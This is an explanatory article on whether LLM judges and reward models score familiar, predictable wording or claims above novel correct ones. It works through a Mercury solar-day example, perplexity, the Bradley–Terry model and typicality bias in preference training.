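# Do LLM judges and reward models favor familiar claims over novel correct ones?

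## How LLM judges and reward models work, and what counts as familiar

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score an answer, compare two answers, or mark an answer correct or incorrect. A reward model also scores answers, but developers train it to do so on records of which answers raters preferred. They then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

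LLM judges and reward models learned from existing text and preferences, which is some reason to suspect that they mark down unusual material even when it is right. Researchers have tested this in many ways, but they have not all meant the same thing by "familiar", and that causes much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

### A true claim that sounds false

NASA's *Mercury Facts* puts Mercury's solar day, the time from one sunrise to the next, at 176 Earth days, twice as long as its 88-day year. The day is this long because Mercury turns on its axis only three times for every two orbits of the Sun, according to ESA's *Meet Mercury*. Mercury spins in the same direction as it orbits, so each orbit cancels the effect of one turn on the Sun's position in the sky. Three turns minus two orbits leaves one sunrise every two Mercury years.

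The claim is a good test because a Mercury day can be measured in two ways. NASA's *All About Mercury*, a page for children, lists a day as 59 Earth days but also gives 176 Earth days between sunrises, which is the solar day. The 59-day figure is the time Mercury takes to rotate once relative to the stars. A grader that overlooks the word "solar" can therefore reject a true claim and cite a real NASA figure as support.

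### Three ways to prompt a judge

The usual division of LLM judges into three forms comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of the practice. (Other authors divide the field differently: *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging, the last meaning that the judge ranks several answers at once.)

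In the simplest setup, an LLM judge scores a single answer. Under a prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 after considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Because accuracy is only one of these criteria, a lower score for an unfamiliar answer isn't by itself evidence that the judge judged it false. For example, a judge could accept that Mercury's day is longer than its year and still score a one-line answer 60 because it is too brief.

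A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and name the better one or declare a tie. This brings out small differences that individual scores may miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. The comparison prompt from the 2023 study, reproduced in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It also instructs the judge to give credit for "level of detail", which is hard to separate from length, and leaves the judge to work out how.

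Finally, the developer can give the judge a reference answer, which is a trusted answer or solution to compare against. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) does this in mathematics, where the judge grades a student's solution using a rubric and the reference. References help, but only moderately. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5. The answer that people had preferred got the better score 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one.

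For the Mercury claim, a judge given a reference answer of 176 and 88 only has to compare numbers, and no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But it is now measuring how similar an answer is to the reference, and a correct solution that takes a different approach may seem very different.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model. They replace the last part of the network, which predicts words, with a layer that outputs a single number (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the rater's choice marked in each pair. The raters may be paid annotators, people voting on sites such as Reddit, or another LLM.

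A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

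Suppose someone asks whether a solar day or a year lasts longer on Mercury. A reward model gives the false answer, "The year lasts longer," a reward of 2.0 and the true answer, "The day lasts longer," 1.0. The formula then predicts that a rater will choose the true answer with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.

Training adjusts the rewards to reduce a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose the false answer, the loss here is only 0.31, because the model gave that choice the higher probability. If the rater chose the true one, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the reward of the true answer and lowers that of the false one.

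The formula contains no term for truth. If a rater finds the Mercury fact absurd and marks it down, training reduces the loss by making the reward model mark it down too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

Some types of reward model do learn from correctness. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels of right and wrong final answers, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Judges and reward models are also less separate than their construction suggests, because many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference data that reward models learn from. A reward model can therefore pick up the judge's tendencies.

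### Measuring how predictable a text is

Predictable wording is the easiest kind of familiarity to measure, because a language model gives a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of one). The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. These products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood.

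Take the two four-word answers to the Mercury question, with invented probabilities and with each word counted as one token:

| Word | Probability in "The day lasts longer" | Natural log | Probability in "The year lasts longer" | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| day / year | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| lasts | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| longer | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
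| Whole answer | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.16 | −1.83 |

The log-likelihoods are −4.61 for the true answer and −1.83 for the false one, and the whole difference comes from a single word. (The columns add up only roughly because of rounding.)

Log-likelihood has an awkward property: every added word lowers it, so a long text looks improbable merely for being long. Perplexity removes the effect. For a text of n tokens with probability P,

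perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/n)

The true answer has a perplexity of 3.16, the fourth root of 100, and the false answer has a perplexity of 1.58, the fourth root of 6.25. Jurafsky and Martin interpret perplexity as the weighted average number of possible next words. Their example is a language with three equally likely color words, which has a perplexity of exactly 3. When "red" takes 80% of the probability, the perplexity of a text that is mostly "red" falls to 1.89, even though the language still has three words. High log-likelihood and low perplexity both mean that a text is predictable.

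Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so wording that is familiar to one judge may be unfamiliar to another. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, adds that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models that split it differently are unreliable. The chapter also notes that training for predictability does nothing to enforce truth. In the invented example, the false answer is the more predictable one. This will be unusual, since most of what people repeat about the planets is correct. A judge that relied on predictability would therefore often be right, but it would go wrong when a false answer was more predictable than the correct one.

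### Four meanings of familiar

An experimenter who calls an answer familiar may mean that its wording is predictable, that the judge has seen its claim before, that it is written in the judge's own style, or that it is the usual length.

| What is familiar | Mercury example | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year" against "Two Mercurian years pass between one dawn and the next" | Log-likelihood or perplexity under the judge |
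| Claim | "Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun" against "Mercury's solar day outlasts its year" | How often the claim occurs in training text or in the prompt, or whether it became known only after training |
| Author | The judge's own explanation of the solar day against one by a person or another model | Who or what wrote the text |
| Length | Three paragraphs on the solar day against one correct line | Number of words or tokens |

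The distinctions matter because each kind of familiarity can make a judge appear to favor familiar claims. A judge may give the one-line answer a lower score because of its length, not its claim. For wording, some researchers estimate a typicality weight, which is how much a rater's score rises with log-likelihood when the text's true quality stays fixed.

In ordinary text, the four are correlated. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's answers and measured how predictable the opening 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the answer came from the judge's own family and −1.38 when it came from another, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Changing which model wrote an answer therefore also changes how predictable the wording is to the judge.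 When the researchers controlled statistically for predictability, the preference for same-family answers shrank but did not disappear, so the two effects can still be separated. A cleaner test would change a text's predictability without changing its quality, but this is difficult because rewording an answer can easily make it clearer or more obscure.

### New wording, new claims and new methods

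A claim is novel if the judge's training text does not contain it, or contains it only as an error. The sentence about two years between dawns is new wording for an old fact. The fact itself was once novel. Until the 1960s astronomers wrongly believed that Mercury always kept the same face to the Sun, so a judge trained on 1960 textbooks would have had good reason to reject a 176-day solar day. Today the fact is on NASA's website. It is unfamiliar because it clashes with what people expect of days and years, but it is no longer novel, and a model that gets it wrong probably had the correct answer in its training text.

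A novel method reaches a conclusion by an unexpected route, but the conclusion itself may be well known. For example, you could find the length of Mercury's solar day by looking it up, by watching the Sun from a simulated point on the surface, or by the subtraction above, three turns minus two orbits. A judge with the reference answer "176 Earth days" can check the result of all three methods, but a good score on checking results doesn't show that it can follow the subtraction.

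So a penalty on odd phrasing does not show a penalty on new ideas. It may contribute to one, because new ideas are often expressed in unusual language, but that needs separate evidence.

### A test for familiarity bias

Familiarity bias means that a judge or reward model scores familiar material higher, or accepts it more often, than unfamiliar material that is equally correct. The definition requires equal correctness because, if familiar claims are more often true, even a perfect judge will accept more of them without being biased.

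The test therefore needs four groups of claims. In the invented example below, a judge accepts or rejects each of the 100 claims in each group.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 15 points |
| False claims accepted | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 points |

The judge correctly accepts 95 + 80 true claims and correctly rejects 70 + 90 false ones, so 335 of its 400 verdicts are right. This overall accuracy of about 84% doesn't show either gap. Splitting accuracy by familiarity is even more misleading. The judge is right on 82.5% of the familiar claims and 85% of the unfamiliar ones, so a careless reader would conclude that it handles unfamiliar material slightly better.

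The table shows two kinds of error. False rejection means failing a correct answer, which happens to 5% of familiar truths and 20% of unfamiliar ones. False acceptance means passing a wrong answer, which happens to 30% of familiar falsehoods and 10% of unfamiliar ones. In research, a false rejection loses a sound result, often permanently, because few people recheck rejected work. A false acceptance lets through an error that human readers may also find plausible. Making the judge stricter on all answers reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection, and unfamiliar truths are most at risk because they are already rejected more often than familiar ones.

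Both rows are necessary because testing only true claims cannot distinguish a judge that favors familiar claims from one that lacks knowledge of unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a second judge accepts 95 familiar truths and 70 unfamiliar ones, but 5 familiar falsehoods and 30 unfamiliar ones. On true claims alone, it looks more biased than the first judge, with a gap of 25 points. But it also accepts more unfamiliar falsehoods than familiar ones, so it has no general lean toward the familiar. It is worse at telling true from false when it does not know the subject. Giving it the relevant knowledge, perhaps in a reference answer, would fix this.

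The same design works for scores and rewards, with averages in place of acceptance counts. For a judge that compares answers, the most informative pair is an unfamiliar truth and a familiar falsehood, as in the Mercury question. If the first judge's verdicts were independent, it would reject the truth and accept the falsehood in 6% of such pairs (0.20 × 0.30). With a familiar truth and an unfamiliar falsehood, it would make the same mistake in 0.5% of pairs (0.05 × 0.10), one-twelfth as often.

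## Do judges prefer predictable wording?

LLM judges tend to give higher scores to text that a language model can easily predict. Since 2024, researchers have found this with several judges and kinds of text. It is less clear whether the predictable wording itself raises the scores, because predictable text may also be better text, and most of the studies did not separate predictability from quality.

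### GPT-4 and news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate machine-written summaries of news articles. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset with 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Human experts had already rated them from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the mean perplexity of each group, then did the same for the source articles. These are the results for coherence:

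| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Summary perplexity, grouped by experts' rating | Article perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Article perplexity, grouped by experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that experts rated 5 were slightly more predictable than those they rated 2, which suggests that predictable summaries were a little better. With GPT-4's ratings, the difference was more than six times as large.

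More oddly, the article columns show that GPT-4's ratings also tracked the perplexity of the article, even though it was supposed to rate the summary. The experts' ratings did not. If this were because predictable articles are easier to summarize well, the experts should have rated those summaries higher too. The summaries may instead reuse phrases from their articles, in which case the article and summary results reflect the same effect.

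Averaging over the texts that received each score can exaggerate a difference between raters. A rater who gives very few 5s reserves them for extreme cases, so the texts rated 5 will look unusual in many ways, perhaps including perplexity. GPT-4 and the experts used the scale differently, at least for consistency, where the experts mostly gave 4s and 5s and GPT-4 often gave low ratings. A better measure would compare GPT-4's rating of each text with the experts' rating of the same text.

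### The BiasScore

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, built such a measure, the BiasScore. It has three steps:

1. For each text, calculate the log-likelihood, given the input and the task description.
2. Put the judge's scores and the human scores on the same scale, with the same mean and range, and subtract the human score from the judge's. A positive result means that the judge overrated the text.
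3. Rank the texts by log-likelihood and again by how much the judge overrated them, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ).

A BiasScore of 1 means that the more predictable a text is, the more the judge overrates it. Zero means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse. Here are five invented texts, whose judge and human scores already have the same mean and range:

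| Text | Log-likelihood | Judge's score | Human score | Judge minus human | Rank by likelihood | Rank by overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −11 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −19 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| E | −25 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

The two ranks differ by 1 for four texts and by 0 for text C, so the squared differences add up to 4. With n texts,

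ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

This judge has a strong bias. It gives text D, which people consider perfect, the same score as text A, which they consider poor.

Ohi and colleagues applied the measure to two judges, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, on two tasks. One was data-to-text, which means turning database entries into English sentences, and the other was correcting grammatical errors. Before the researchers tried a correction, the BiasScores were:

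| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Overall | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| | Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| | Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| | Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Grammar correction | Overall | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| | Fluency | 0.36 | 0.16 |

On data-to-text tasks, the bias was larger for relevance and data coverage than for fluency. Ohi and colleagues suggest that this is because fluency, like likelihood, is a property of the text itself, while relevance and coverage also depend on the input. Fluent sentences tend to be likely, so a judge that uses likelihood as a sign of fluency will often agree with people. But a judge that relies on fluency to score relevance or coverage will overrate a fluent sentence that leaves out half the data.

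The SummEval figures fit this explanation. As fluency ratings rose from 2 to 5, perplexity fell by nearly the same amount for GPT-4 (1.44) and the experts (1.32). For relevance, it fell by 2.02 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the experts. But grammar, which is also a property of the text itself, had the highest BiasScore of all.

There are also three problems with the measure:

- The BiasScore formula doesn't adjust log-likelihood for length. A judge that underrates long sentences would get a positive BiasScore even if it were indifferent to wording.
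- Subtracting the human score removes quality only if the judge and the people respond to quality equally strongly. Human ratings are noisy. If the judge tracked real quality more closely than the raters did, it would seem to overrate good sentences, and good sentences are probably more predictable.
- OpenAI did not provide likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama2-13B's instead. (Stureborg and colleagues also used a stand-in for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003.)

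The results are hard to interpret because Llama2-13B's likelihoods stood in for GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 still had about twice the BiasScore of Llama2-13B. It may be the more biased judge, since text that is predictable to one model is often predictable to another. But the likelihoods may also reflect something else that GPT-3.5 scores highly, such as brevity or simple sentences.

### Answers in different languages

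All of those judges are several generations old. *Fairness or Fluency?*, from January 2026, used newer ones and, for its perplexity test, calculated perplexity with the judge itself. It used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. The judge received a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language.

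Most judges leaned toward the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still favored English almost every time, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favored the language of the question. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judges were inconsistent when the same material appeared in different languages, and did worst in languages with little training text.

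One explanation is that English answers are more predictable to the judge. To test this, the researchers compared the difference in log perplexity between two answers with how strongly the judge preferred one of them. For M-Prometheus-14B judging English and Chinese answers, the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge tended to favor the more predictable answer, but perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences (the square of the correlation).

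The judge also preferred English answers when perplexity was equal. At any given perplexity gap, it favored an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a statistical model that already included perplexity improved the fit most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

Even the modest correlation may have little to do with wording. Before measuring perplexity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's usual style, and they counted only the words that carried the answer. This removes much of the difference in phrasing, so the measure largely reflects how probable the judge finds a particular answer. A judge that can answer correctly should give the right answer a high probability. But the researchers warn that the rewriting was imperfect and may have added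 noise, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. They also left GPT-5.1, the only closed model in the study, out of the perplexity test.

### Is predictable text simply better?

People may like predictable text too. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that personal narratives became more predictable when AI models rewrote them. Perplexity, measured with the much older GPT-2, fell by 22.6% with GPT-5.4, 9.4% with Claude Sonnet and 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to find LLM paraphrases of scientific texts clearer and more exciting than the originals, although they often preferred the originals. The two studies used different texts, so they don't prove that predictability made the writing clearer. But a judge that gives LLM-polished prose a higher score may simply agree with human readers.

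However, a text can have low perplexity without being good. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

In their study of four model families, Awuni and colleagues also tried to separate predictability from quality by controlling for answer length and the overall strength of the models that wrote the answers. The odds that the judge preferred an answer were still about 15% higher if it was one standard deviation more predictable than the other. For two otherwise equal answers, this would raise the more predictable one's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%.

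The effect is small, and differences in answer quality may still explain part of it. Controlling for a model's overall strength doesn't account for cases where an answer is both clearer and more predictable than the model's usual work.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came close to changing predictability alone, but it tested retrieval models, which score a document's relevance to a search query. The researchers had Llama2-7B-chat rewrite documents at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less probable words, so a low-temperature rewrite has much the same meaning in more predictable wording. Human annotators checked the quality of the rewrites.

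As the temperature fell, average perplexity fell and relevance scores rose. For one retrieval model, the correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. These correlations are between averages, which hide most of the variation among individual documents. Wang and colleagues then compared human-written documents with LLM rewrites to estimate the effect of perplexity on the score for each of six retrieval models on each dataset. In 10 of the 18 estimates, lower perplexity raised the score by a statistically significant amount. They call the effect relatively weak. The estimates assume that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which would be false if rewriting also made documents clearer.

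Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that LLM judges prefer their own answers because those answers are usually predictable to them. If so, less predictable words should weaken the preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had each judge compare its own answer to a question about a long passage with another model's answer. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges chose their own wrong answers less often.

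But when judges compared answers by two other models, the same kind of replacement changed their preferences much less. This looks more like a reaction to the judge's own writing than a general penalty on less predictable words. Predictability could still explain the result, because replacing a word probably changes how predictable the text is most for the model that wrote it.

In their next experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often. If they mainly followed predictable wording, the paraphrase should have helped the other answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge favors the answer it agrees with. Style still had some influence, since the three larger judges were more likely to choose the other model's correct answer when it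 came with an explanation in the judge's own words.

Two tests in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) also count against a strong preference for predictable wording. In an LLM-based system for scoring written responses, spelling errors had no noticeable effect on scores until they affected more than 30% of characters, and duplicating text generally lowered the score. A system that relied heavily on predictability would have penalized milder misspelling, because misspelled words are hard to predict, and rewarded duplication, because repeated text is easy to predict.

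The other test, in *InterveneBench* (2026), used a more recent judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to grade answers about the design of social science studies. Experts reworded a random 5% of the test items without changing their meaning, and the scores remained stable. This is reassuring, but the experts were not trying to make the wording more or less predictable. The average score could also have stayed stable because scores rose for some items and fell for others.

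Reward models have ranked answers less accurately after rewording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased prompts and answers and tested whether reward models still ranked the better answer first. A reward model with standard training lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning questions and 11.8 on safety questions. Since the study paraphrased both answers, the drop shows that the rankings are unstable, but not that they favor predictable text.

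The size of the problem depends partly on how the model calculates a reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs using the same training data and the same underlying language models. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a final layer that outputs the reward. An implicit reward model calculates the reward from how much training has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability. Implicit reward models relied more on the particular words in an answer, and they were usually less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers.

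## How familiar text earns a higher score from reward models

If raters prefer predictable answers, a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. The reward model is also built on a language model that has already learned which words are common, and some of that may carry over into the rewards.

### A preference among human raters

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe the reward for an answer with a simple formula:

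reward = q + α × log p₀

Here q is the answer's true quality, α is the typicality weight, and p₀ is the answer's probability under the base model (the language model before preference training). The full formula also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues expected α to be positive because psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to believe statements that are easy to process.

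They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Then they used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate α, which measures how strongly the difference in average log-likelihood per token predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with likelihoods from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

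When one answer was more predictable than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher rating were 1.42 times as high if predictability was measured with Llama's likelihoods, and 1.47 times as high with GLM's. This raises its chance of getting the higher rating from 50% to about 59%. Awuni and colleagues' estimate for LLM judges corresponds to about 54%, but the two studies used different answers and controls.

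The test measured bias in human raters and used language models only to compute the likelihoods. It did not include a reward model, but one trained on these ratings would learn the same preference.

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear writing is probably more predictable. Length could also matter. Later words in an answer have more context and are usually easier to predict, so longer answers tend to look more typical per token. Both effects may make α too high.

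The test may also miss something, because it holds *rated* correctness fixed, not actual correctness. If raters mistook a familiar falsehood for a fact, the test would count their mistake as part of the answer's quality. So α mostly reflects a preference among answers that raters considered equally correct, and it cannot show whether they wrongly rejected unfamiliar truths.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed all 28,283 pairs, controlling statistically for correctness. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, which they describe as slightly smaller effects. However, the odds ratio per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83, because the answers in the full set differed more in predictability.

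Their checks on four other preference datasets were simpler. For 2,500 pairs from each, they counted how often each of five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, against 50% by chance. The checks didn't control for correctness, so the rates could be above chance because good answers happen to be more predictable. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people, and its rates were similar to those in HelpSteer2, which has human ratings.

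### How training sharpens the distribution

A small preference among raters can have a large effect on a model trained with their ratings. Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model. The strength of the penalty is β. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximize

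Σ p(y) r(y) − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. The solution is standard, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ p(y) − 1), where λ is a constant.
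2. Differentiate with respect to p(y) and set the result to zero: r(y) − β(log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Rearrange this to get log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. In other words, p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Zhang and colleagues then replace r(y) with q(y) + α log p₀(y). The typicality term becomes another power of p₀(y), which gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

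where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is zero, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers keep the odds they had in the base model. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and the more typical answer gains at the expense of the other.

Suppose that a base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The original odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1, so the trained model gives the two answers about 94% and 6% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

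| α | β | Exponent | More typical answer | Less typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.57 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.57 | 0.01 | 58 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

The example has a serious weakness because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the *whole* answer. These are equal only for single-token answers. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the difference in their averages is a hundredth of the difference in their totals. The exponent is then 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or 1.057, and the split moves only from 60/40 to about 61/39.

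The bias can still do harm in long answers, because they can differ in likelihood by much more than 60 to 40. In the matched HelpSteer pairs, an answer one standard deviation higher in per-token likelihood had 1.42 times the odds of winning. Training with β = 0.1 raises this factor to the tenth power, so the bias would multiply the more typical answer's likelihood relative to the other by about 33.

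The result also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training has reached the best possible solution, which it rarely does. The reward must be on the same scale as in the Bradley–Terry formula, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The model being trained must also start from the base model that supplied the likelihoods, but developers often start from a model that has already had some training on example answers.

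Even without typicality bias, training can make a model's answers less varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10^43 times as likely if the KL penalty weight β is 0.001, a value the paper describes as commonly used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing average reward. Repeated answers from a model are therefore weak evidence that its raters preferred typical text.

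### How much better an unfamiliar answer must be

Under the same formula, a less typical answer earns a higher reward than a more typical one only if its quality q is higher by more than α times the difference in their log-likelihoods.

In the invented Mercury example, the false answer was 16 times as likely as the true one (0.16 against 0.01), so the difference in log-likelihood is log 16, or 2.77. Each answer has four tokens, so the difference per token is 0.69. With α = 0.57, the true answer needs the following lead in quality:

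| | If α applies to whole answers | If α applies per token |
|---|---|---|
| Lead needed for an equal reward | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Share of unbiased raters who would prefer the true answer at that lead | 83% | 60% |
| Lead needed to be equally common after training with β = 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.67 |

The per-token column matches how Zhang and colleagues estimated α. On that reading, the true answer earns the higher reward if more than 60% of unbiased raters would choose it. That threshold is easy to reach if most raters know the fact or look it up. But if they don't know which answer is right, they will split about evenly, and the false answer will earn the higher reward. The bias therefore matters most when raters can't check a claim, which will often be the case with new research.

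The last row is higher because the true answer also starts from a lower probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a less likely answer becomes as likely as the other only if its reward is higher by β times the difference in log-likelihood, here 0.1 × 2.77, or 0.28. If the two rewards are equal, it stays less likely whatever the value of β.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts that reward models will favor typical text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested what ten reward models do favor. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They did the same for "the best thing ever" and "the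 worst thing ever".

More frequent English words tended to score higher. But positive words are also more frequent in English, and they are better answers to two of the three questions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive or negative each word was. This is how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for frequent words:

| Question | Before the control | After the control |
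|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

After the control, the preference remained in half of the 30 tests. It was common for "worst" but mostly disappeared for "best", where much of the original result seems to be due to the positive meaning of frequent words. Christian and colleagues compare the remaining preference to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suggest that reward models inherit this preference from the language models they are built on.

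Frequency is a crude measure of familiarity because it doesn't depend on the question. "The" is one of the most frequent words in English but a very unlikely answer to any of these questions. A frequent word may also be a better answer for reasons unrelated to its sentiment. And despite the preference for frequent words, one Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to rare ones, including "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own.

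### Preferences inherited from the base model

If reward models inherit preferences from their base models, those built on different base models should differ even when they learn from the same ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

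For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation). On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

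Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, both before and after they were trained to follow instructions. So reward models tended to rank higher the words that the language model from their own family was relatively more likely to produce.

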